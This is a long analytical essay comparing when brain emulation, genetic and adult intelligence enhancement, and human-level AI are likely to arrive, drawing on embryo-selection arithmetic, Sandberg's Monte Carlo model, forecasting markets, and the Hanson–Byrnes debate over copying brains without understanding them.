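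Several professional societies in genetics have condemned polygenic screening, and the most recent clinical evidence gives it little support. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, found that differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest and concluded that clinics should not routinely use such screening on its own. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, who provided most of the available data. The score that Aporia describes kept 64% of its strength in a sample of black Americans.

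The need for IVF limits the use of embryo screening more than the price of screening does. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to screen five embryos, while a cycle of IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States and involves weeks of hormone injections and minor surgery. Only 2–3% of American babies are conceived through IVF, and Branwen doubts that the share could ever exceed about 10%. Public opinion is another obstacle. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry, lists surveys in which between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. The most recent of those surveys is from 2015, and approval of IVF itself was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

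US federal law does not restrict which traits parents may select embryos for. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious medical conditions, so a British clinic could not let parents select for IQ.

### Several generations in a laboratory

Much larger gains appear in Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. A blog post that discusses their table, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), explains that it comes from a simulation of ten million couples whose embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of ten adds 11.5 points. The formula gives the same result, 1.54 × 7.5, and it shows how far the gain depends on the assumed spread:

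| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain with a score explaining 10% of variance | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 points | 24.3 points |

A spread of 7.5 points among siblings requires a score that explains half of the variance in the population, but the newer commercial score explains about 16%. Shulman and Bostrom's arithmetic is right, but it assumes geneticists know nearly everything about how common variants affect intelligence. Even so, they thought selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

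They expected far larger gains from repeated selection. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would test a set of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos for the next round. Each round would take six months or less, compared with decades for a human generation. A child's expected score is the average of its parents' scores, so crossing two embryos that are each 11.5 points above average would preserve the gain, and the next round of selection would add to it.

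If every round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add about 58 points in two and a half years, and ten rounds would add 115 in five years. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, five rounds would add about 26 points. Actual gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one depends on.

The method also has a social drawback. Technicians would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the final embryos would be less closely related to the couple who raised them. Branwen guessed that a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Laboratories might recover this by offering the same enhanced embryos to many families, which would weaken the family connection further.

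#### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Iterated selection depends on making working eggs and sperm from stem cells, and so does a simpler method that many parents might prefer. If a clinic could turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells and then into hundreds of eggs, she could avoid egg-retrieval surgery and have many more embryos to choose from. The best of 500 embryos would be about 10 IQ points above their average if the genetic score used to choose it explained 10% of the variation in IQ, or 23 points above with the spread among embryos that Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Failed transfers would matter much less, since the second and third best of 500 are almost as good as the best.

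Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs made this way, but doing the same with human cells is harder. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. The resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

A cell also needs more than the right DNA. Chemical marks on the DNA control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm carry a particular pattern that an embryo needs in order to develop. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of germline methods, calls reproducing this pattern the main bottleneck. Benson-Tilsen's 2026 *FAQ* still lists stem-cell biology as the work that remains.

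Laboratories have a medical reason to develop this technique even if nobody wants to use it to raise intelligence, because infertile couples and same-sex couples would use it to have children related to both of them. But nobody can use past progress to forecast when it will arrive, as they might to forecast the price of DNA sequencing. Branwen points out that human cloning also seemed close after scientists had cloned other mammals.

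#### Many edits at once

Gene editing would depend much less on luck than embryo selection, because a tool such as CRISPR changes chosen letters of the DNA, while selection can only pick the embryo that happened to inherit the most helpful variants. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that the best of 500 embryos would be about 12 IQ points above the parents, while 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50. More data on which variants matter could more than double the gain from the same number of edits.

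The Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed in 2018 that children could be born from edited embryos. He injected CRISPR into embryos to change a single gene, hoping to protect the children from HIV. Three children were born and were reportedly healthy six years later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Editing a newly fertilised embryo can't produce large gains in intelligence. The editors have to finish before the first cell divides, about a day after fertilisation, or different cells will end up with different DNA, and using too many editors at once kills the cell. The 2025 essay puts the practical limit at perhaps five edits, while intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

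Stem cells would allow more time for editing. A laboratory could edit a few letters of their DNA, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, discard any with mistakes and repeat until one line of cells had hundreds of correct edits. It would then have to turn one of those cells into an embryo, but stem cells normally lose the ability to form a whole organism soon after they leave an embryo. In December 2023 Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported that changing one amino acid in a protein used to make stem cells greatly increased this ability, apparently in human cells too. If the method works well in primates, it could remove the main obstacle to editing on this scale.

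Editing would also require geneticists to know more than selection does. Children tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect of its own can serve in a score as a marker for an unidentified one nearby that does have an effect. That is enough for choosing an embryo, which inherits both, but editing the marker would do nothing. The estimate of 50 points allows for some of this uncertainty by using statistical methods to pick out the variants most likely to be the cause.

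In 2025, at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to research embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing inherited disease. They can't yet offer it to American patients. Since the end of 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately modified embryo. Britain also bans clinics from implanting edited embryos.

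### Would the largest gains be real?

With a gain of 50 points, someone who would otherwise have scored 100 would score 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches. This falls short of strong enhancement. Someone who would otherwise have scored 125 would score 175, which about one person in 3.5 million reaches, and a method that reliably did this would count as strong enhancement. Critics and advocates disagree most about gains of this size.

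In Benson-Tilsen's calculation, a genetic score that explains about 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of roughly one-third. A laboratory would therefore have to raise the score by 10 standard deviations to raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. No one has ever been born with a score that high, so predicting such a gain means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

Critics doubt that the effects of variants would keep adding up so far beyond the natural range. Suppose that hundreds of variants all make neurons fire slightly more readily, and that most people's neurons fire a little less readily than would be best. Each variant would look helpful in today's data, but a person who had all of them might have neurons that fired far too easily, which could cause epilepsy. Studies of ordinary people would not reveal this, because nobody in them carries enough of the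 variants at once.

*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, a 2025 study, found no change at high scores in the relationship between polygenic scores and cognitive and educational outcomes. People who scored three standard deviations above average did one to two standard deviations better than average on these outcomes as adults. This is good evidence against an early plateau, but the data cover less than a third of the range that Benson-Tilsen's calculation requires.

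*How to Make Superbabies* cites chicken breeding as a sign that human traits could move far beyond their present range. Breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing genetic variants. But they worked over many generations and could discard birds that did badly, and modern broiler chickens are unhealthy. The essay attributes their poor health to breeders who cared mainly about productivity, and recommends that the first edited people stay close to the natural human range. Laboratories that followed this advice might still produce people as able as the most able so far, but they would give up the most extreme gains.

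Natural selection provides another reason for doubt. If a variant made people more intelligent and had no disadvantages, evolution should have spread it to everyone long ago. Variants that raise intelligence but remain uncommon may therefore have hidden disadvantages. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of these disadvantages no longer matter. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but anyone with plenty of food can meet its needs. Selection also can't remove slightly harmful mutations as fast as new ones arise, so a laboratory could improve a genome by removing them without introducing a disadvantage.

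Some side effects are already known. Genetic variants associated with higher IQ and more education, for example, are also associated with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. The 2025 essay on trait selection responds that this risk doesn't make parents regret a naturally clever child's intelligence, and that choosing an embryo only picks from the same natural variation. This is persuasive for a gain of five points, but for a gain of fifty the same correlation would imply a much larger change in risk, and studying naturally clever children couldn't show how large.

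Geneticists can't yet explain some of the results behind the scores. In one large British study, variants that raised intelligence in people who carried them tended to go with lower intelligence in children whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. The sceptical essay on embryo screening questions whether the variants work in opposite directions, and suggests that unknown errors may produce this pattern and also distort the scores. Such errors would matter more as laboratories used the scores to make larger changes.

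Editing is also risky because the tools sometimes cut or change DNA in the wrong place. Checking the DNA of each line of stem cells would catch most such mistakes before a pregnancy began. But researchers would learn only as the children grew up whether hundreds of correct edits were harmful in combination.

### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults appeal to people who think there may not be time for a new generation to grow up. Adults can also consent to the treatment.

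#### Drugs

Correcting nutritional deficiencies and reducing lead exposure can raise intelligence. Commenters on *SRG 4*, notes from 2014 on Bostrom's book, put the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3–4 IQ points and the gain from falling lead exposure in the United States between the late 1970s and early 1990s at perhaps 5. Most of the benefit comes from protecting the developing brain, and these measures do little for healthy adults. Stimulants can make tired people more alert, but no drug has been shown to make healthy adults much more intelligent, and Bostrom thought none was likely to. According to the notes, Branwen would not be surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, added 3 points.

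Supporters of adult methods hope for a different kind of drug. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, but many of these may act through a few signals that control how neurons grow and connect. A drug that adjusted one such signal might have the same effect as many gene edits, perhaps by restoring some of a child's ability to learn. Studies of tissue removed during brain surgery give some encouragement. In one group of patients, differences in the size and branching of neurons accounted for about a quarter of the variation in IQ. But the neurons may have grown that way during childhood, and nobody has shown that a drug could safely produce the same growth in adults. The signals involved also affect cancer and epilepsy.

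#### Editing, transplants and implants

Gene editing in the adult brain would use the tools of embryo editing on billions of neurons. Nobody has tried it in people to raise intelligence. The editors would reach only some of the cells and would damage the DNA in others, and many of the relevant genes act before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen therefore gives an optimistic ceiling of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That estimate assumes that scientists can get the editors into enough of the brain's cells, which is still difficult.

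Surgeons have transplanted neurons into people on a small scale to treat brain damage and disease. For enhancement, Benson-Tilsen describes growing more than 100 million neurons or suitable stem cells in a laboratory and implanting them. Small pieces of human brain tissue have connected to the brains of mice, which suggests that a transplant could join existing circuits. Researchers don't know how to grow neurons of high enough quality, or whether a human brain could use the extra cells. If the speed of communication between distant brain regions limits intelligence, more neurons might add nothing.

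Brain implants have the best record in patients. They relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and people with paralysis have used them to control robot arms and to communicate. But they restore abilities that most people already have. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's argument that a healthy person would gain little from a faster connection to a computer, because eyes and ears already supply information quickly and the brain's own processing is the more likely bottleneck. Surgery would add serious risks. One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because every brain stores concepts in its own way.

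Benson-Tilsen agrees about computers but sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to brain tissue. Half of the human brain consists of long-distance wiring, and artificial links between distant regions might be faster than nerve fibres. Two people could also link their brains, which might need fewer connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a large effect on one person's problem-solving would need more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so engineers can't just insert a hundred times as many.

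#### Why adult methods may not be faster

In the 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that a method for enhancing adults would be better if it worked within a couple of decades, but doubts that one will without a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Billions of people already carry different combinations of genetic variants, so geneticists can learn which variants go with intelligence. No comparable record exists for experimental brain treatments. To get one data point, a researcher would have to treat a volunteer, wait perhaps a year and measure the result. An effective treatment might take years to show its full benefit, as the person learned to think in new ways. People also get better at IQ tests with practice, so repeated testing would make the treatment's effect harder to measure. Animal tests could help establish safety, but there is no good way to measure in a mouse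 the kind of intelligence that matters in people.

Adult brains are also harder to change. They have already pruned many connections and lost much of their early flexibility, and the developmental processes that compensate for small disturbances in childhood have stopped. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make billions of neurons much harder to reach than a single cell in a dish. Parents' demand for healthy children already funds progress in fertility medicine, while most adult methods would serve small groups of patients.

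These are strong reasons to expect slow progress, but the comparison favours germline methods less than Benson-Tilsen suggests. The *FAQ* says that these methods probably don't need a full test from treatment to adult intelligence, because natural variation already provides so much evidence. That is convincing for a gain of a few points. But nobody alive has a polygenic score ten standard deviations above the average, and a proper test on a child with such a score would take as long as the child takes to grow up. An adult trial might need several rounds of a year or more each and still finish sooner, if researchers had a treatment worth testing. At present, germline methods can build on stem-cell techniques that already work in mice, whereas none of the proposals for adults has been shown to make a healthy person substantially more intelligent.

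## What do forecasts, surveys and bets say about the order?

None of the main forecasts, polls or bets compares emulation with biological enhancement. Forecasters have usually either given a date for the first human emulation or estimated the chance that it will come before human-level AI. Recent forecasters overwhelmingly expect AI to come first, but their dates for emulation range from 2028 into the next century, partly because they make different assumptions about how much AI will speed up neuroscience.

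### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the outcome and repeats the process many times, which produces a range of dates instead of a single guess. In each run, Sandberg's program:

- drew the level of detail that an emulation needs, most often a detailed model of neurons' electrical activity, and estimated the computing power required;
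- drew a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–$1 billion;
- fitted an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data on computing power per dollar, and found the year when the budget would buy enough;
- drew a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning would begin, and added about ten years, give or take ten, for scanning to succeed;
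- added a separate and much more variable delay, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

The emulation arrives when the last piece is ready:

arrival year = latest of (computing, scanning, neuroscience)

If computing were ready in 2045, scanning in 2040 and neuroscience in 2062, the first emulation would arrive in 2062.

People cite two medians from this work, 2059 and 2064. In the first versions of the paper, Sandberg used computing data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and the median was 2059. In version 1.2 he used a 2006 dataset instead, which moved the median to 2064, so 2064 is the figure to cite. In an appendix, Sandberg replaced the S-curve with steady exponential growth, which moved the median to 2115.

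| Assumption about computing | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Runs where computing never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 2006 data (version 1.2) | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, 2001 data (earlier versions) | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, given enough time |

The dates leave out the runs in which computers never became powerful enough. If we count those runs as failures, version 1.2 gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064 and 60% by 2080. With the earlier data, the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25%, and the chance that it ever arrives is slightly below half. Sandberg warns against treating the share of failures as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible.

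Hanson objected to these failures when discussing the version with the 2059 median. Because an S-curve flattens, the cost of computing levels off near a floor. Budgets in the model don't grow either, so a project that can't afford an emulation once the curve has flattened never will. Hanson found it very implausible that brains grown in wombs would stay cheaper than factory-made machines for ages, and added that a fixed budget seems to imply an end to economic growth.

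The objection is a good one, but removing the floor made the median date for emulation 51 years later in Sandberg's results. Every run eventually succeeds with exponential growth, but the date is later because the exponential curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Letting budgets grow, as Hanson suggests in his second point, would make computing affordable sooner.

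Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs of version 1.2, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Work since 2014 suggests that computing is less of a constraint than this. The team at Fudan University has already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental obstacle than computing power. The arrival date therefore depends more on the delay in neuroscience, which Sandberg called the hardest part to estimate. Forecasters would normally look at how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects are similar until the work is well advanced.

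Human emulation may also arrive with less warning if the obstacle is neuroscience rather than computing. If computing is the obstacle, researchers would emulate small animals first and then wait for more powerful computers. A late discovery in neuroscience could instead make human emulation possible soon after a long period without apparent progress.

The model doesn't limit how much a project can spend on scanning, although the 2026 memo's estimate for one human brain is about $4 billion. It also doesn't separately account for AI speeding up the research. Sandberg describes the results as largely a combination of his own guesses. The model is most useful for showing how the date shifts when one of those guesses changes.

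### Dates from crowds and from one expert

Metaculus is a website that pools predictions from volunteers. In October 2025, the median answer to its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. Only 173 people had contributed, and the question isn't due to be settled until 2300. Someone who predicts 2150 will never learn whether they were right, so they have little reason to think hard about it.

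Forecasts from such small pools can be unstable. A related question asked forecasters to estimate the largest number of people who would be uploaded in any five-year period if somebody emulates a human brain by 2100. The median was 74,900 at one time and 93,700 at another, with 52 forecasters both times. When the median was 74,900, the range was 302 to 15.7 million people. Even an accurate estimate would be of little use for predicting economic effects, because one uploaded person could be copied many times.

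Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, gave earlier dates. On the question *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer?*, they gave a 34% chance by 2040, a further 18% by 2050, and 11% to "never", which puts the median just before 2050. The definition was demanding, since a journal or reputable institution would have to announce that a person's memories, personality and consciousness had been uploaded. But only about 300 units of play money had been traded, so one trader could have moved the odds a lot.

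Schons, writing in Asimov Press, bases a forecast for brain emulation on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts. Schons expects that researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that works, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

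Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the date for human emulation could easily slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. That range includes the Metaculus median. Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not reproduce any one person's memories and personality. Copying a particular person would take longer.

### Will AI come before emulation?

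*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported an informal poll of 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence, about 41% of those invited to answer. One question was how closely the first machine with human-level intelligence would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered it, 8 chose emulation, 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one. With so few answers, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even three-way split.

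The same participants' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. They also underrated IBM's Watson, which beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. Their median estimate of its chance of winning was 64.5%.

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the conclusions of a two-day workshop held after its 2011 summit. The participants' best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, mainly because this would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. Readers discussed the conclusions in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?* One said the report predicted that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation, but doubted this because knowing how neurons work doesn't show how to assemble them into a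 mind. Another replied that researchers would have the brain as an example to follow and could copy its simpler parts first. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the experts' views were collected.

By 2025 forecasters gave emulation little chance of coming first. In October of that year, 434 people on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) put the chance at 1%. Another 88 gave the same answer when asked whether mind uploading would happen before AGI (artificial general intelligence, a looser name for human-level AI). The 2011 poll's figure of a quarter isn't directly comparable, because it is the share of people who chose emulation as the most likely option, not the chance they gave it. Everyone in that poll could have given emulation at least a 20% chance, including those who chose something else.

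Daniel Eth, who has published research on emulation, became more pessimistic over time and put the chance that emulation would arrive before any other kind of human-level AI at about 3%. Most of that 3% came from scenarios in which both take a long time. Eth explained the estimate in a comment on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, where traders put the chance of such an upload at 38%.

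The market's condition is useful because it separates the difficulty of emulation from the speed of AI. Eth estimated a 1% chance that emulation would come first and arrive by 2053, and a 40% chance that there would be no AGI by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about 2.5%, one-fifteenth of the market's 38%. The estimate based on Eth's numbers is probably the better guide, because only 324 units of play money were traded in the market and someone who thought 38% was far too high had little to gain by correcting it.

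#### Hanson's bets

Hanson has bet money on the opposite view. One bet, against Matthew Barnett, is on whether emulations will come before AGI built from scratch. Barnett posted a question about the result on Metaculus, where 71 forecasters in October 2024 gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. The forecasters could be wrong, but Hanson had underestimated AI before. He also bet that the GPT language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and Metaculus forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning.

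Hanson made a separate bet with Joshua Fox at even odds. The bet is settled when machines at or above human level first control more computing power, including that of human brains, than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if emulations, or systems closely derived from them, control most of the machines' share at that point, and Fox wins otherwise. The loser pays the value at that time of $3,000 invested in a stock index fund on the day of the bet. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense.

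Under these terms, Hanson could win even if purpose-built AI arrives first, because emulations could still overtake it before machines control more computing power than people do. For designs that fall between emulation and ordinary AI, Hanson and Fox agreed to decide whether the system was closer to a copy of one human brain's connections or to the general algorithms in the AI journals of the time, so neuromorphic AI could count for either side.

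Even odds show only that Hanson put emulation's chance at about 50% or higher and Fox put it at about 50% or lower. Hanson hoped more people would offer bets so that a market price would emerge. He said he favored emulation because adapting a complex system is usually much cheaper than designing a replacement from scratch.

### What forecasters assume about AI

Most forecasts of when emulation will arrive aren't conditional on how AI develops. The Metaculus median of 2073 combines futures in which AI solves neuroscience within months, futures in which AI makes little difference, and futures in which machines do the work and people no longer bother to copy brains. Readers can't work out from the median when emulation would arrive in any one of these futures.

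*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumed that AI would help a great deal. In the scenario, AI companies build systems at the level of human experts early in 2027, and these automate AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of that year. *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025), a message to an online discussion group, reports that the scenario lists brain uploading as an emerging technology from April 2028 and an existing one from October 2028. Emulation would therefore arrive about ten months after superintelligence.

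The scenario's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published it, but their median dates were later. One of them suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. However, the scenario's interval between superintelligence and emulation doesn't depend on the starting year, and it is close to the six months to over a year estimated in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

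Metaculus forecasters were far less confident that uploading would follow quickly. In November 2025, 76 of them put the chance at 1% on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (Aldred, 2024). This is compatible with the memo's estimate, which is for how quickly a superintelligence could produce an emulation if somebody paid for the microscopes and laboratories. AGI may arrive years before superintelligence, and the forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would want to pay. Schons doubts that even very capable AI would shorten the whole process much, because so many steps involve handling living or preserved tissue and have to happen in sequence.

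### Comparing emulation with enhancement

Nobody in these polls and markets gave a date for strong enhancement. Shulman and Bostrom's 50-year outlook comes closest, but it concerns embryo selection, which would not produce strong enhancement on its own. So the best available check is to count back from a date for emulation to when an enhanced child would have to be born.

If the first human emulation arrives in 2073, strongly enhanced children born by 2053 would already be working, and those born by 2038 could be leading research. If it arrives in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic date, they would have to be born by 2028 to be working and by 2013 to be leading research. No laboratory is likely to produce such children by 2028, so in that case only a method that enhances adults could bring biological enhancement into the workplace first. If emulation is delayed 50 years, to 2098, as Schons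 allows, children born as late as 2078 could be working before it arrives.

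## Do the arguments that emulation comes last hold up?

Emulation comes last only if both human-level AI and strong biological enhancement arrive before it. Byrnes argues that AI will come before emulation, because anyone able to emulate a brain would already know enough to build AI. Benson-Tilsen argues that germline methods will too, because less of the work on them remains. Either argument could be right without the other, and progress in AI has affected them differently.

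### Can anyone copy a brain without understanding it?

Byrnes's argument, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, rests on four premises:

1. A brain contains more biological detail than anyone could measure and simulate, so researchers have to find out which details matter.
2. To do that, they have to learn what the parts of the brain are for, including the parts that learn.
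3. Anyone who knows how the brain learns can write AI that learns the same way, without scanning anybody.
4. The knowledge would spread, because researchers publish their results and secrets are hard to keep.

It follows that brain-like AI will arrive before emulation, or at most a couple of years after it.

Byrnes illustrates the third premise with two imaginary programs. The first, copied from a brain without understanding how it works, would be an enormous list of each neuron's properties and connections. Its owner could run the person but do little else, because random changes would mostly break it. The second, written by people who understood how the brain works, would look like ordinary machine-learning software, with readable learning algorithms and a huge table of numbers that held one person's memories and desires. Its owner could discard the table and retrain the algorithms from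 scratch to get an AI.

Hanson thinks the blind copy is possible. *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, one of Hanson's essays, argues for it in four steps:

1. To make a mind, engineers need a working substitute for something. For AI it is the whole brain, but for emulation it is only the brain cell.
2. What a cell does for the brain is fairly simple. It takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. A model can ignore how the cell reproduces or defends itself.
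3. If cells are simple to model, emulation also needs less detailed scans and smaller computers.
4. A whole brain does a vast range of tasks, so a substitute for it is probably complex.

Emulation should therefore be the easier of the two.

Hanson and Byrnes disagree most about how simple cells are. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Hanson argues that evolution shaped brains to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else in it. He gives this as the reason artificial ears and eyes work. Hanson also observes that people on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the brain's chemical signals can still do most jobs. *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* objects that one computer can emulate another only because engineers design computers to be easy to reason about, and that natural selection does not favor designs for being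 easy to reason about.

Byrnes's examples lend that objection some support. When a mother suckles her young, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release pulses of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and could reach the cells unusually easily, but they still needed about twenty years to build a model in which the cells' own properties produced the pulses. In the 2008 model, the cells release signals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive them. In lobsters, a circuit of about thirty neurons drives movements of the stomach. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain what it does.

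Timing also causes trouble. Animals learn to avoid a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, and the neurons involved appear to retain a trace of the food through chemical changes that last up to eight hours. An experimenter who tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would get results that made no sense.

Byrnes also questions whether modelling cells would save any work. Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand kinds of working circuit, because only about 20,000 genes specify the whole body. If there are nearly as many odd kinds of cell and synapse, modelling them all would take about as much work as working out every circuit.

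None of this rules out blind copying. Shiu's fly model predicted feeding reflexes from the wiring and a single constant, as Hanson might have expected. But it could not learn, and Hanson's evidence is weakest on learning. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition points out that people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, while sedatives such as benzodiazepines stop people forming memories. Moment-to-moment activity therefore seems robust, but the rules by which connections change seem sensitive to small chemical differences. A rough copy might be able to hold a conversation but not learn well enough to keep a job. Hanson's argument also doesn't imply that emulation will come soon, since the same passage allows up to a thousand years for biologists to understand how brain cells process signals.

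Byrnes's second premise is also open to doubt. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AI modelled loosely on the brain needs more conceptual understanding, while emulation needs more understanding of detail. A team could in principle gather the details without grasping the concepts. In practice the difference probably favours AI, because engineers who didn't understand one part of the brain could replace it with their own design. A team copying a particular person could not do that without changing the person.

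A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests avoiding the neuroscience. Researchers would film and record a mouse in minute detail, then train an artificial network until its virtual mouse behaved identically. If that worked for people, it would refute the claim that uploading requires understanding the brain. But the network would match a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing what causes them, so Zanichelli and colleagues would class it as a simulation. The approach would also depend on the training methods that are already producing AI.

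### What AI progress did to Hanson's expectation

Hanson's argument assumes that AI progress is slow as well as that cells are simple. In an interview for Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he said that ordinary AI, at its rate of progress up to then, would take two to four centuries to reach human ability across the board, while emulation might plausibly arrive within about a century. Eth noted how much would have to happen in that gap for the scenario in Hanson's 2016 book about an emulation economy. Emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers and take over most of the economy before anybody built another kind of human-level AI, even though some of the emulations would be trying to build it.

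Reviewers saw the weakness at the time. *The Age of Em* (2016), a review that shares the book's title, called it especially uncertain whether emulations would, as the book assumes, live through many subjective centuries (centuries as a fast-running emulation would experience them) before anyone built AI from scratch. *AGI Timelines* (2016), from the same blog, reported the writer Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had rejected surveys with validated methods and relied on informal ones.

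Hanson nevertheless became more confident. In the book, he gave at least a 5% chance that its analysis would usefully describe the future, and about three years later, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised this to 80%. By then he was no longer relying on emulations to come first. He wrote that ordinary software might already do most mental work by the time emulations arrived, and that the book would still be a fair guide if emulations earned only 10% of world income. He more or less ruled out a single team suddenly inventing general intelligence, an idea he called "pretty crazy".

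AI then improved in small steps, but very fast. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI agents became good enough for substantial programming projects at the end of 2025. Companies had used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning (training that rewards success), but had made no visible progress on the supposed obstacles, such as the inability to go on learning after training. The length of software task that AI could complete half the time doubled every seven months until mid-2024, and every four months after that. Hanson was right that no single insight would be enough, but the many small steps are taking years instead of centuries.

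These results refute the last step of Hanson's argument more than the first three. A substitute for much of what a brain does may well be complex, but training produced that complexity, so engineers did not have to design it. Emulation would still be behind AI even if cells were as simple as Hanson believes. The expectation that AI will come first also no longer depends on Byrnes's argument, because purpose-built AI would have a lead of decades over any project to emulate a human even if Byrnes were wrong about blind copying.

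### Germline methods and the wait for a child

Benson-Tilsen argues that strong germline methods should be ready before emulation because they can build on existing genetic data and on fertility medicine that parents already pay for. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would also work, but is extremely difficult.

The *FAQ* makes the comparison with emulation only in passing and gives no dates, but the state of the two fields supports it. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs made from stem cells, while nobody has mapped a mouse's brain, let alone emulated one.

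The conclusion is about when a method works, though, and a working method produces a baby. Benson-Tilsen accepts a delay of at least 15 or 20 years before the child can contribute anything, and agrees that germline methods would be almost useless against the dangers of AI if AI arrived within 15 years. Allowing a year for conception and pregnancy and twenty for growing up:

first enhanced worker = year the method works + 21

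If the germline method works in 2040, the first enhanced people start work in 2061. An emulation that could do a job in 2055 would arrive fifteen years after the method but start work six years before those people. So Benson-Tilsen's order holds for working minds only if emulation takes at least 21 years longer than the germline method. That is quite possible if emulation gets no help from AI.

### How long would emulation take after human-level AI?

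The 2026 memo assumes that very capable AI would do the tracing, planning and software almost for free. What remains is physical work, and most of it has to happen in order:

- Laboratories grow neurons and measure how they change. Each batch takes one to three months to mature.
- They test the whole process on at least one mouse brain, and probably several. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to record an important protein in a human brain could not go back for it. This takes several months at least.
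- They scan the human brain. To finish in a year, they would need about 16,000 microscopes and a total workforce of 1,500 to 4,000, or robots to replace them. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year.

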